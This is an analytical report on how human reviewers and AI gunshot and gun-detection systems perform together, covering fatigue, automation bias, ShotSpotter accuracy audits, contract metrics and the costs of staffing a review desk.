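Feedback that concentrates on misses can make people more willing to report a target. In a simulated mammogram task, Kunar and colleagues gave people summaries that exaggerated their misses, and the usual bias against reporting a target reversed. An employer shouldn't mislead reviewers, but it can show them every real gun they rejected and every false alarm they escalated, and leave out the thousands of harmless objects, such as umbrellas, that they correctly dismissed. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable effect from periodic summaries, but all their data on these came from a single publication.

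### Long sessions and breaks

During and after the Second World War, researchers noticed that radar operators and other observers missed more signals after about half an hour. In one experiment, Royal Air Force observers watched a clock hand for two hours, looking for jumps of two positions instead of one, and their performance fell after 30 minutes. In a more recent laboratory study, *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur*, participants missed 40 percent of rare targets in the first block of trials and as much as 76 percent by the last, though these percentages are rough because each block contained only two rare targets. When targets were frequent, misses fell from 29 to about 17 percent.

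European rules require airport screeners to stop examining X-ray images after 20 minutes and take a break or switch to another task. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, tested a longer limit at a working airport for four months. They let 22 screeners continue for up to an hour, while 19 others kept to about 20 minutes. Both groups found about 86 percent of planted threats. In the longer sessions, detection fell over time only when images arrived quickly. Screeners in the longer sessions could stop when they felt tired, and averaged 35 minutes, so the study is better evidence for a limit of 30 or 40 minutes than for an hour.

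In an earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez, when screeners examined more than 5.4 images a minute, their detection rate fell from 94 to 92 percent after 20 minutes and to 87 percent after 30. At slower rates it stayed stable.

Breast screening shows even less sign of fatigue. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analysed the mammograms of more than a million women, which 360 experts had read at their own pace. Cancer detection did not fall across 200 consecutive cases read without a break of 20 minutes or more. The experts worked faster, and the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66 to 3.24 percent. In a Norwegian study of about 610,000 women, however, cancer detection fell slightly, by 0.2 per 1,000 over the first 100 cases, and false positives fell much more.

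Someone who reviews 2,000 gun-detection images in ten hours averages 3.3 a minute, which is below the rate at which accuracy fell in Meuter and Lacherez's study. But alerts probably arrive in bursts, for example when schools let out. Calling in a backup reviewer when the queue grows may prevent more misses than scheduling breaks alone. Airport and hospital studies also provide little evidence about the tenth hour of a shift, or about a quiet night when a reviewer waits 20 minutes for the next alert.

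Who reviews the images matters more than how long they have been reviewing. *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024) examined 642,035 decisions on planted threats by 1,482 screeners at the large European airport mentioned above. Working in a quiet remote room instead of at the noisy checkpoint raised the detection rate by 1.14 percentage points. Detection fell slightly during a session in both places.

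The differences between screeners were much larger. In Latscha and colleagues' statistical model, a checkpoint screener one standard deviation better than average would miss about 8 percent of planted threats, and one a standard deviation worse would miss about 20 percent. A review team could gain more by testing applicants on realistic images and retraining or reassigning its weakest reviewers than by shortening everyone's sessions. Breaks are still worthwhile for the reviewers' own sake.

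### Following the machine's label

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from AI. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for about 80 percent of cases when the suggestion was correct and 20 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy dropped less, from 82 to about 46 percent.

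People trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave AI-trained doctors advice from a chatbot. Doctors whose advice included some deliberate errors scored about 73 percent on diagnosis, compared with about 85 percent for those whose advice had no planted errors.

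Reviewers are probably less likely to trust a machine too much when it is usually wrong. Queensland's vendor reviewers reject about 95 percent of the cases the software flags, so they can hardly be treating a flag as proof. Reviewers are more likely to trust a machine that is nearly always right or that gives a persuasive explanation. A review desk can check for this by showing the same images to two groups, one with the machine's label or description and one without. If the label causes more errors when the machine is wrong than it prevents when the machine is right, reviewers should record their own verdict before they see it.

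### The Michael Williams case

Reviewers can also be too ready to overrule a machine. In 2020, Chicago police and prosecutors accused Michael Williams of shooting a man inside his car, using ShotSpotter data as evidence. ShotSpotter's algorithm had classified the sound as a firecracker with 98 percent confidence, but a reviewer quickly changed it to gunfire. Williams spent nearly a year in jail before a judge dismissed the case for insufficient evidence, the Associated Press reported.

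The dismissal raises the question of how much evidence a few seconds of listening can supply, though it doesn't show that the reviewer misheard. If the 98 percent score was reliable, the odds against gunfire were at least 49 to 1. For gunfire to be as likely as not, a gun would have to be 49 times more likely than a firecracker to produce what the reviewer heard. For 99 percent certainty, it would have to be about 4,850 times more likely.

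The score may have been badly wrong, in which case the reviewer had good reason to ignore it. ShotSpotter could check this by taking sounds with a known source that its algorithm had labelled as firecrackers with high confidence and counting how many were gunshots. It could do the same for the sounds that reviewers relabelled. Without both counts, nobody can tell whether such reversals usually correct mistakes or create them.

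When a reviewer strongly disagrees with a confident machine, there is good reason to ask a second person. Police could still get the first verdict immediately, since they may need to send a patrol car within a minute. Prosecutors have months, so someone who doesn't know what the machine or the first reviewer decided can listen to the recording before it becomes evidence.

### The clarinet and the customer's standard of proof

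On 9 December 2025, ZeroEyes alerted police to a man in camouflage at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, holding a suspected weapon "in the position of a shouldered rifle". The school went into lockdown, and an officer searched classrooms without finding him. Dispatchers then reported that a closer look at the image suggested the object was a band instrument. The officer found a student with a clarinet among the children hiding in the band room, according to The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025).

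The student had dressed as a soldier from a Christmas film for a themed dress-up day, and said he had not realized how he was holding the clarinet. News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet* reports that he was also wearing a tactical vest. The superintendent said the system had worked as intended, and the principal asked parents to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon.

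Sam Alaimo, who co-founded ZeroEyes, told The Washington Post that the company had not made a mistake and that the school agreed. He said the picture strongly resembled a person about to start shooting, and that sending police was better than not sending them. He also said superintendents and police chiefs want an alert "if you have a fraction of a doubt".

This argument about costs is coherent. If catching an attacker is worth $10 million and a needless police visit costs $5,000, as assumed earlier, even a one in 2,000 chance of a real attacker justifies calling police. If frightening a whole school and sending armed officers into it does $100,000 of harm, the chance has to be at least about one in 100.

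The calculation also assumes that anyone with a gun is an attacker, but most people in ZeroEyes' confirmed alerts were not. If only one in 1,000 were, the average benefit of an alert would fall to $10,000. With $5,000 of harm from a false alarm, a reviewer should then send an alert only if the chance of a gun exceeds one in three. Alaimo's best reply is that this case was unusual. The student seemed to be aiming a rifle down a school corridor, and a real gunman in that pose would very probably be an attacker.

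Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union argued that a person who is told that a computer has seen a gun, and that seconds may be critical, will err on the side of calling it a weapon. Amanda Klinger of the Educator's School Safety Network warned that false reports cause "alarm fatigue" and can create danger when armed police arrive expecting a shooter. A low standard of proof lets more false reports through. If these make staff doubt the alerts, each real alert prevents less harm, and the case for keeping the standard low gradually weakens.

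Sending police may have been reasonable, but the reviewer still misidentified the clarinet. ZeroEyes can't alert customers whenever there is the slightest doubt that an object is harmless and also keep its promise that they can treat every alert as a real threat. A company that counts the clarinet alert as a success will also report fewer errors than the school's parents would.

Customers can also influence the standard reviewers apply. New York's police asked ShotSpotter for definite verdicts, which removed the option of reporting doubt. It would be better for the vendor and customer to agree in writing how likely a threat must be before each response, and for the alert to state how sure the reviewer is. The reviewer or a colleague should also keep examining the picture after dispatching. At Lawton Chiles, a closer look identified the instrument while the officer was still searching.

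### A second reviewer

A second reviewer helps most when the first one's misses are random. People searching for a T among Ls reliably miss 5 to 10 percent of clearly visible targets. Wolfe and Choi (2025), in *Error-prone states in visual search*, cite research showing that a person who misses one of these targets is usually no more likely than before to miss it when they search the same display again. A second look, even by the same person, should therefore catch most of the missed targets.

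Suppose two reviewers each miss 30 percent of guns, independently of each other. If either can raise the alarm alone, the pair will miss only 9 percent. If both must accept the alert, as when a vendor's desk passes alerts to a school district's desk, the pair will miss 51 percent. Requiring both to accept therefore makes the rare-target effect much more damaging.

Becker and colleagues cite one study in which a second reader reduced the rare-target effect and another in which it didn't. Both readers see few targets, so both may require too much evidence before reporting one. The breast-screening experiment *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding test cases did not improve sensitivity over using two readers. A review team therefore has no clear reason to expect more from planted images than from a second person, though planted images cost much less.

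The second reviewer has to decide without seeing the first verdict, or the two judgements won't be independent. In English breast screening, two experts examine each woman's mammograms separately. In a large trial, they worked through each batch in opposite orders so that they would not both reach the same case late in a session. The change made no difference in short sessions, which fits the finding that the experts' detection didn't decline.

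A second, independent reviewer may not correct a mistake caused by the image itself. A clarinet that looks like a rifle to one hurried reviewer may look like a rifle to another. For such alerts, a few more seconds to look, a video clip or another camera angle would probably help more than a second opinion on the same still image.

### Does adding a person improve accuracy?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two performed better alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision. The combination tended to beat both when the person was better than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

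At most review desks, unlike in those experiments, a reviewer sees only what the detector has flagged. Accuracy is a poor measure of the result, because someone who rejected every alert would almost always be right. It is fairer to compare the detector and reviewer together with the same detector working alone, at a threshold strict enough to produce the same number of false alarms.

The example of the imaginary gun detector can show when a reviewer is worth having. The detector catches 90 percent of guns before review, and its scores follow the bell curves used earlier. As before, the reviewer lets through one in 1,000 ordinary false alerts and half of those caused by close look-alikes, such as replica pistols.

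| Look-alikes among false alerts | False alarms a year after review | Guns the detector would catch alone at that rate | Flagged guns the reviewer must accept to do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 52% | 57% |
| 1% | 22 | 63% | 70% |
| 10% | 186 | 76% | 85% |

A reviewer who accepts 95 percent of flagged guns improves the system in every row. A reviewer who misses 30 percent of them, like Wolfe's volunteers, helps when there are no look-alikes, makes almost no difference when look-alikes are 1 percent of false alerts, and makes the system worse when they are 10 percent. At 10 percent, the detector and reviewer together would catch 63 percent of guns, while the detector alone would catch 76 percent with the same number of false alarms.

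Without human reviewers, real detectors may do worse than the bell curves imply, particularly if they score replica pistols as high as real ones. A vendor can replace the invented figures with its own by showing its reviewers pictures of planted guns, ordinary false alerts and look-alikes, then running the detector on the same pictures at a stricter threshold.

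## Measuring the accuracy of the whole chain

A buyer can rarely test a detector and its reviewers separately. Buyers see the dispatched alarms, what responders find when they arrive, and occasionally a real event that raised no alarm. ShotSpotter is the best case for studying how to judge a system from this evidence, because several US cities have audited it. The company says it is 97 percent accurate, but auditors in New York found that 8 to 20 percent of its alerts were confirmed as shootings. Both figures are for the whole system, after human reviewers have listened to the sounds.

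### Where the 97 percent comes from

ShotSpotter paid a consulting firm to check its claim. According to Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022), the system was 97.69 percent accurate from 2019 to 2021, when it sent customers about 672,000 alerts. Customers said no gunfire had occurred in 0.36 percent of cases. Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023) reports 97.63 percent accuracy and 0.36 percent false alerts for 2022.

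Edgeworth worked from the company's own records of errors. A record begins when a police department tells ShotSpotter about a possible mistake. The company then investigates and decides whether it was one of four kinds of error:

- an alert when there was no gunfire
- a shooting that the system detected but did not report to police
- a shooting that it did not detect
- an alert more than 25 metres from the true location.

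The company may also decide that the police were wrong, or that the gunfire was of a kind it doesn't promise to detect, such as shots indoors. Edgeworth compared the records with a sample of the monthly scorecards that customers receive and recalculated the accuracy rate.

Under this method, an alert counts as correct unless a customer complains and the company agrees. Officers who find an empty street usually have nothing definite to complain about, so the alert they responded to counts as correct.

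Edgeworth tested whether customers who seldom report errors had inflated the score. When it left out the 10 percent of customers with the lowest reporting rates, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, so those customers had little effect on the average. The test doesn't measure how many errors the other customers overlook. If police everywhere reported only one error in ten, the true error rate would be about 24 percent instead of 2.4 percent.

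### What New York police found

The New York City Comptroller examined what officers found when they responded to the alerts. Police counted a shooting as confirmed if they recovered a gun, ballistic evidence or video, found a victim or witness, made an arrest, or had a 911 call reporting it. By that standard, they confirmed 20 percent of alerts in July 2022, 17 percent in September 2022, and between 8 and 13 percent in each month from January to June 2023. ASIS International reported that officers investigated 7,262 incidents over those eight months that they could not confirm as shootings.

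The auditors examined June 2023 most closely:

| Outcome | Alerts | Share | Average investigation | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 122 | 13% | Not included | Not included |
| Unconfirmed | 771 | 82% | 32 minutes | 411.2 hours |
| Unfounded | 47 | 5% | 20 minutes | 15.7 hours |
| All alerts | 940 | 100% | | 426.9 hours |

The 426.9 hours amount to almost 36 twelve-hour shifts if one officer answered each call, and twice as many if two did. The police replied that officers already on patrol answer the alerts, so the city doesn't call anyone in on overtime. Those officers could still have spent the time on something else.

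"Unfounded" means officers decided the sound was something other than gunfire, such as firecrackers, while "unconfirmed" means only that they lacked evidence of a shooting. Precision was between 13 percent, if none of the unconfirmed alerts were real, and 95 percent, if all of them were.

Even 95 percent is hard to reconcile with Edgeworth's false-alert rate of 0.36 percent. At that rate, 940 alerts would include three or four false ones, but New York's officers identified 47. Edgeworth's figures cover all customers and end in 2022, so New York may have done worse than average in June 2023. Police may also fail to report many of the false alerts they identify.

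Some confirmations may be wrong too, because a resident can mistake a firework for a gunshot and call 911 about the same bang that ShotSpotter misclassified. Residents had called about 89 of the 122 confirmed shootings in June, though police may have had other evidence for many of those.

### How both figures can hold

The 97 percent figure treats an unconfirmed alert as correct, while the 13 percent figure leaves it out of the successes. To estimate the true precision, a buyer needs to know how often police can confirm a shooting that really happened:

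precision = share of alerts confirmed ÷ share of real shootings that police can confirm

This assumes the confirmations are right. If New York's officers confirmed half of the real shootings they attended, precision in June 2023 was about 26 percent. For precision to have been 95 percent, they would have to have confirmed only about one real shooting in seven.

ShotSpotter's owner, SoundThinking (2024), argued in a letter to the comptroller that real shootings often leave little evidence. It pointed out that revolvers don't eject shell casings, that people who fire from a car may leave with the casings inside it, and that victims and witnesses often refuse to cooperate. The company attached recordings of unconfirmed alerts that it said even an untrained listener would recognise as gunfire. The police agreed that confirmed shootings were a poor measure. They said detectives might confirm more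 shootings later, but the department doesn't track those cases.

The company is right that an unconfirmed alert is not a proven mistake. Its recordings are good evidence that some of the unconfirmed alerts were real, but the company chose which recordings to present, so they can't be used to estimate how many. To find out, the city could draw recordings of unconfirmed alerts at random, mix them with recordings of known gunshots and firecrackers, and play them to experts who don't know which are which.

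The Minneapolis Office of the City Auditor's *Overview of Municipal Evaluations on Gunshot Detection Systems* (2024) reports that the company responded to a similar audit in Chicago by arguing that an alert is itself digital evidence of gunfire. That argument is circular when the question is whether the alerts are correct. The recording is evidence, but someone other than the company's reviewer has to judge it.

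Data from two North Carolina cities give a rough idea of how often police can confirm real gunfire. In *Evaluation of Durham's ShotSpotter Installation*, Cook and Soliman (2024) found that police confirmed a shooting 45 percent of the time when a resident called 911 about the same noise as a ShotSpotter alert. In *Evaluation of Fayetteville's ShotSpotter Installation*, Gettleman and Kendall (2025) found that the share was 67 percent. If police could confirm the same share of all real shootings in each city, ShotSpotter's precision was about 36 percent in Durham and 49 percent in Fayetteville.

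The true figures could be higher, because shootings that nobody reports probably leave less evidence. They could also be lower, because some noises that prompted both an alert and a call were presumably fireworks. But precision in Durham could have been 97 percent only if police confirmed just one real shooting in six.

### A score that rises with false alerts

New York did hold ShotSpotter to a performance standard. From March 2022, the contract required the system to detect at least 90 percent of outdoor gunfire in the areas it covered, excluding silenced guns and small calibres, and to locate it within 25 metres. The police measured this with a formula:

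score = published ÷ (published + missed + false negatives)

"Published" incidents are the alerts that reviewers sent to police. "Missed" incidents are confirmed shootings that the system did not detect. "False negatives" are shootings that the system detected but a reviewer or the software dismissed. If a borough's score fell below 90 percent in at least two months of a quarter, the company owed the city a credit worth two weeks of that borough's fees.

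In February 2022, the month before the target took effect, ShotSpotter published 105 alerts in Manhattan, missed 25 shootings and had five false negatives:

105 ÷ (105 + 25 + 5) = 105 ÷ 135 = 78 percent

Now suppose that the company had also sent police 100 alerts about fireworks. It would have caught no more shootings, but its score would have risen:

205 ÷ (205 + 25 + 5) = 205 ÷ 235 = 87 percent

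With 165 extra false alerts, it would have reached the 90 percent target. There is no evidence that the company did this deliberately, but the contract gave it no reason to avoid false alerts and a small reason to send more.

The score measures sensitivity only if every published alert is a real shooting. The formula counts a miss only when the shooting is confirmed, but it counts every published alert, confirmed or not. If police had confirmed a fifth of Manhattan's 105 alerts, the best citywide rate in the sampled months, ShotSpotter would have caught 21 of 51 confirmed shootings, or 41 percent.

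ShotSpotter scored below 90 percent in Manhattan in eight months of 2022. It blamed noise, dense buildings and the type of construction in Harlem, and moved or replaced some sensors. In the first half of 2023, it scored above 90 percent in all five boroughs, but police confirmed no more than 13 percent of its alerts.

The figures that go into the formula are more useful than the score. In 2022, the system failed to detect 156 known shootings in Manhattan and had another 57 false negatives, which were shootings it picked up but that were then dismissed. More sensors might have caught some of the 156 but would have done little to reduce the 57. The city can't tell how many of the 57 were reviewers' mistakes, because the contract counts those together with sounds that the software dismissed automatically.

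### What counts as confirmed

Confirmation rates from different cities are not comparable unless they use the same definition. Gettleman and Kendall tried three definitions in Fayetteville, where ShotSpotter started in September 2023:

| Evidence of a shooting | ShotSpotter alert only | Alert and 911 call | 911 call only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A matching case in public data on crimes against persons | 1.5% | 13.2% | 5.8% |
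| A police incident number | 17.8% | 49.1% | 18.0% |
| Any evidence, witness, victim, arrest or report in the ShotSpotter log | 23.7% | 67.2% | No data |

Police confirmed either 1.5 percent or 23.7 percent of the alerts that came without a 911 call, depending on the definition of a confirmed alert, so a critic and SoundThinking could truthfully cite very different figures. The strictest definition leaves out many real shootings, such as shots fired into the air, because they may not be recorded as crimes against a person. Gettleman and Kendall concluded that their data could not show how accurate the alerts were. SoundThinking's reply, *Evaluation of Duke Law Study on Fayetteville’s ShotSpotter Installation*, emphasised faster and more precise police responses, which do not show how many alerts were real.

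Gettleman and Kendall also found that months with more recorded gun crimes had more 911 calls about gunfire, but that this link was no longer statistically significant once they added ShotSpotter alerts. This is weaker evidence of false alerts than it seems, because the alerts began partway through the period, while gun crime was falling. Adding them would have weakened the link even if every alert had been real.

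In Pittsburgh, 63 percent of ShotSpotter alerts from 2018 to 2023 were "productive", according to the City Controller's *Department of Public Safety ShotSpotter System* (2025). But that includes alerts that police closed as "no report needed", about 45 percent of the total, and without them the figure would be around 18 percent. Police classed another 25 percent of alerts as "unfounded", five times the share in New York, though the two police forces may well use the word differently.

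Comparing alerts with 911 calls in the same city avoids some of these problems, because the same officers classify both. It measures only relative accuracy, however, so a system that matches the public can still send police to many false alarms. In Pittsburgh, police classed 24 percent of 911 calls about gunfire as unfounded, almost the same share as for ShotSpotter alerts. Fayetteville's police opened incident reports at nearly the same rate for alerts and calls. In Durham, police confirmed 34 percent of the shootings that residents reported but only 16 percent of those that ShotSpotter reported.

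Missing records also affect the rate. The Minneapolis Office of the City Auditor reports that Chicago's inspector general found evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 of 50,176 alerts, or 9.1 percent. That total includes 8,346 alerts with no recorded outcome. Excluding them would raise the rate to 10.9 percent.

All of these cities used ShotSpotter's human reviewers, so their results measure the software and the reviewers together. In Pittsburgh, staff at the police's own monitoring centre could also check alerts by listening to the recording and looking at nearby cameras.

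Phoenix uses a different system, FireFLY, made by Crime Gun Intelligence Technologies. Software classifies the sounds, and the police can listen to the audio themselves, according to *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech* (Buchanan, 2026). On 2 December 2026, the city council voted to spend up to $6.1 million on another five years of the system. An internal police evaluation found that response times had fallen from 18 minutes to 12 in the areas with sensors, and a small university study from 2021 offered "preliminary support". Neither result shows how many FireFLY alerts are false. Buchanan had asked the police for more recent evaluations but had not received them.

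San Francisco also reviewed its use of ShotSpotter in 2026. According to SoundThinking's *San Francisco's Biannual Audit of ShotSpotter Technology*, the city's supervisors must find that the benefits outweigh the costs and risks, that the policy protects civil rights, and that the system won't discriminate. None of these tests sets a maximum error rate, though weighing the benefits would be difficult without one.

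### Estimating misses from independent reports

Police can't search the scene of a shooting that nobody reported. A buyer can estimate how many shootings a detector misses by taking those that came to light in some other way and counting how many produced no alert.

In Durham's one-year trial of ShotSpotter, which ended in December 2023, police confirmed 209 shootings that residents had reported. ShotSpotter had sent alerts for 96 of them, a sensitivity of 46 percent, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

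Cook and Soliman give a higher figure, 60 percent, by dividing the confirmed shootings that ShotSpotter detected by all the confirmed shootings that police knew about. That total includes 73 shootings that police knew about only from ShotSpotter, all of which count as successes, but it leaves out any that both ShotSpotter and the public missed. The 46 percent figure avoids this bias.

The 46 percent figure could be too high for gunfire in general, because residents probably report the loudest and most serious shootings, which may also be the easiest to detect. On the other hand, the 209 cases include shots fired indoors or inside vehicles, which ShotSpotter doesn't claim to detect reliably.

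Serious cases are more informative because few of them stay hidden. During the trial, police knew of 52 shootings that wounded or killed someone. Residents reported 50 of these, and ShotSpotter sent alerts for 26. Of the 26 without a usable alert, eight were failures of the system:

- in four, it produced no signal
- in three, a reviewer wrongly decided that the sound was not a gunshot
- in one, the alert gave the wrong location.

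If the other 18 were all outside what ShotSpotter promises to detect, it detected 26 of 34 eligible shootings, or 76 percent. The 50 percent figure is more useful to a city that wants to know about its shootings, but a figure closer to 76 percent is better for judging whether the company kept its promise.

Durham's results also allow a rare estimate of the reviewers' own sensitivity. They accepted 26 of these shootings and rejected three, a sensitivity of about 90 percent. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 73 to 98 percent. That range includes the 95 percent assumed for the imaginary gun-detection desk in earlier examples, but also much lower rates.

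Other buyers can use the same method with different records. A hospital's list of gunshot patients could replace 911 calls. A school could use its records of confiscated weapons and check whether each weapon had been visible on a camera. A building firm could use thefts its staff discovered in the morning.

### Staged tests

Some events, such as a gunman entering a school, are too rare to measure accuracy from real cases, so they have to be staged. To test a gunshot detector, police can fire guns into a bullet trap at places and times that the vendor doesn't know in advance. To test cameras, a trained tester can carry a replica gun through an empty building. The police dispatcher and anyone nearby must know about either kind of test, and someone must be ready to stop a response. The reviewers should not know, or they will be more alert than usual.

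The test should include difficult conditions about as often as real events would involve them. A detector that recognises a rifle held in front of the main entrance may miss a pistol held low at the far end of a corridor. Testers should also use harmless look-alikes, such as firecrackers or umbrellas, to find out how often reviewers pass them on as real threats.

Staged shootings can also help settle the argument in New York. If officers who didn't know about the test went to places where someone really had fired a gun, the share of shots they could confirm would be the missing value in the precision formula. The tester would have to behave like a real shooter, for example by sometimes picking up the casings, and a supervisor would have to keep the officers safe.

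### The counts a buyer should demand

A vendor's single accuracy figure usually hides where the errors occur. A buyer should ask for counts at every stage, covering the same places and dates:

| Stage | Counts | What the buyer can calculate |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | Pictures or hours of sound examined, events flagged, events dismissed automatically | How many false alerts reach reviewers |
| Reviewers | Alerts accepted, rejected and left unanswered | How much sorting people do |
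| Responders | Alarms confirmed, disproved, unresolved and without a record | Highest and lowest possible precision |
| Independent reports and staged tests | Real events never flagged, flagged but rejected, and dispatched | Sensitivity, and which stage caused the misses |

Queensland publishes totals for most of these stages for its phone and seatbelt cameras, but few other customers do. Houston's police released two of these totals for ShotSpotter. From December 2020 to February 2023, the system picked up 15,449 possible gunshots, and reviewers passed 5,450 to the police and rejected the other 65 percent. Someone should check a random sample of the 9,999 rejected sounds for real gunfire.

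The vendor should record times as well. In June 2023, New York's police received alerts an average of 43 seconds after the sound. In Durham, 93 percent of alerts arrived within 60 seconds. Fayetteville's median was 56 seconds, although Gettleman and Kendall discarded 53 of 880 alerts because the recorded times were implausible. These measurements broadly support the company's advertised speed.

A contract should set separate targets for sensitivity and precision, so that the vendor can't meet one by sacrificing the other. It should define what counts as a confirmed event before the service starts, and someone other than the vendor should decide disputed cases. Unresolved alarms should be counted separately. If they make up 82 percent of the total, as in New York, the buyer should first investigate a random sample of them.

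### How many cases a claim needs

A short run without errors proves little. If a system makes an error in a share p of cases, the chance that it makes none in n independent cases is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this equal to 5 percent shows how many error-free cases a buyer needs to be reasonably confident that the error rate is no higher than p. The answer is approximately:

n = 3 ÷ p

| Claim | Cases needed with no errors |
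|---|---|
| Catches at least 90% of real events | About 30 staged events |
| Catches at least 97% of real events | About 100 staged events |
| No more than 1% of dispatched alarms are false | About 300 alarms |
| No more than 0.1% of dispatched alarms are false | About 3,000 alarms |

A detector that missed one staged gunshot would need about 160 tests to support a claim of 97 percent sensitivity, instead of the 100 needed with no misses.

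The same rule applies to rejected alerts. If an expert checked a random sample of 300 of Houston's rejected sounds and found no gunshots, up to 1 percent of the rest could still be gunfire, or about 100 missed shootings.

The cases also have to be independent. Three hundred pictures of the same umbrella on the same camera are closer to one test than to 300. The vendor must not choose the cases after seeing the results, and the count should start again after a major change to the software or reviewers.

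### Claims of zero false positives

The head of security for schools in Charles County, Maryland, says that gun detection there has produced no false positives. Even if the district had received 30 alerts and all had been correct, the true share of false alerts could still be almost 10 percent. With 10 alerts, it could be about 26 percent.

The claim also depends on what counts as false. Charles County apparently counts a toy gun as a correct detection, which is reasonable in a test of the software but less reasonable to a parent whose child the police have searched. If a vendor can also count an alert about a clarinet as a success, as ZeroEyes did, no number of alerts can disprove its claim. A buyer should insist that any object other than a gun counts as a false positive, and should count replicas separately.

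A large vendor would also struggle to prove that its false-alarm rate is very low. ZeroEyes confirms roughly one gun a day. A company that dispatched alarms at that rate would need more than eight years without an error to show that no more than one alarm in 1,000 is false. By then, it would probably have replaced its software and many of its reviewers.

A detector that never raises an alarm has no false positives, so a buyer who is given a false-positive rate should also ask how many staged guns the system caught during the same period, with the same threshold and the same reviewers on duty.

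## Staffing a review desk and what it costs

A review desk needs enough people on duty at every hour that an urgent alert rarely waits behind others. The number of reviewers needed depends on how many alerts arrive in an hour, how long each takes to judge, and how many the employer is willing to let wait. Because alerts arrive unpredictably, the employer has to pay reviewers for a good deal of time when they have nothing to review.

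### Calculating the number of seats

Suppose a gun-detection vendor has 10,000 cameras, each camera produces two alerts a day, and a reviewer needs 15 seconds for each alert. These are assumptions, and a real vendor should replace them with its own figures. They imply 20,000 alerts a day, or about 833 an hour. The desk's load is the average number of reviewers who are busy at any moment:

load = alerts per hour × seconds per alert ÷ 3,600 = 833 × 15 ÷ 3,600 = 3.47

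Four seats could handle that load if alerts arrived at regular intervals. In practice several may arrive within a few seconds, followed by a minute with none. Call centres have the same problem, and their planners use a formula called Erlang C to calculate the probability that a call will have to wait, as Call Centre Helper's *The Erlang C Formula* explains. With A as the load and N as the number of seats, it is:

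chance of waiting = W ÷ (1 + A + A²/2! + … + Aᴺ⁻¹/(N − 1)! + W)

W = (Aᴺ ÷ N!) × N ÷ (N − A)

The exclamation mark means multiplying a number by every positive whole number below it, so 4! is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. Each term before W represents the time when a certain number of reviewers are busy and at least one is free, and W represents the time when all of them are busy. The result is therefore the share of time when no reviewer is free to take a new alert.

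A second formula gives the share of alerts that wait longer than T seconds, where h is the average number of seconds a review takes:

share waiting longer than T = chance of waiting × e^(−(N − A) × T ÷ h)

The table applies both formulas to the example. Its last column uses the staffing costs explained below.

| Seats | Alerts that wait | Alerts that wait over 10 seconds | Time reviewers are busy | Yearly cost per camera |
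|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 72% | 51% | 87% | $115 |
| 5 | 37% | 13% | 69% | $144 |
| 6 | 17% | 3% | 58% | $173 |
| 7 | 7% | 0.7% | 50% | $202 |
| 8 | 3% | 0.1% | 43% | $230 |

Suptask's *Erlang C Calculator* gives a typical call-centre target as answering 80 percent of calls within 20 seconds. Five seats would easily meet it, with 95 percent of alerts reaching a reviewer in that time. But a third of alerts would still have to wait, which is too many for a vendor that advertises a response in three to five seconds. Eight seats would fix that but cost 60 percent more, mostly for time when reviewers are idle.

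Erlang C assumes that alerts arrive independently. Real alerts can come in clusters, because one person carrying an umbrella past six cameras may trigger all of them, and this makes waits longer than the formula predicts. The formula also assumes that review times vary a great deal, so if every review took almost exactly 15 seconds, waits would be shorter than predicted. A vendor can check the estimate by replaying a month of recorded alerts through a simulated desk.

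### From seats to employees

A seat that is occupied around the clock needs someone for 168 hours a week. The number of employees it takes is:

employees per seat = 168 ÷ hours each employee spends reviewing per week

ZeroEyes schedules its reviewers for four ten-hour shifts a week. If holidays, illness, training and breaks take up an average of five of those 40 hours, 35 remain, and staffing one seat for all 168 hours of the week takes 4.8 employees. Eight seats need about 38. If each employee costs $60,000 a year in pay, taxes and benefits, the desk costs about $2.3 million a year, or roughly $230 per camera or 32 cents per alert. Managers, offices and software would be extra.

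Five hours is a modest allowance. If more frequent breaks cut each person's reviewing time to 32 hours a week, a company would need 42 reviewers instead of 38.

The example's workload of about 1,040 alerts per seat in ten hours is realistic, since ZeroEyes warns applicants that they will see hundreds to thousands of images in a shift.

### Why halving the alerts doesn't halve the cost

If a better detector or a stricter threshold halved the number of alerts, the load would fall to 1.74. Five seats would then leave 3.5 percent of alerts waiting, and six would leave 0.9 percent. The vendor could therefore cut two or three of its eight seats, but not four. Its labour cost would fall by only 25 to 38 percent, so each remaining alert would cost more to review.

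Small desks need proportionally more spare capacity because a few extra alerts can occupy every reviewer. At a large desk, a burst of alerts from one customer often coincides with a lull from another. The next table uses the same assumptions and changes only the number of cameras.

| Cameras | Seats | Alerts that wait | Yearly cost per camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 3.5% | $2,880 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 5% | $576 |
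| 10,000 | 8 | 3% | $230 |
| 100,000 | 47 | 3% | $135 |

A school with 100 cameras that staffed its own desk around the clock would pay more than 12 times as much per camera as the vendor with 10,000. Its reviewer would be busy for about 50 minutes a day. This cost difference is the main financial reason for schools to share a vendor's reviewers, and it gives large vendors an advantage over new competitors.

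### Busy hours and fireworks nights

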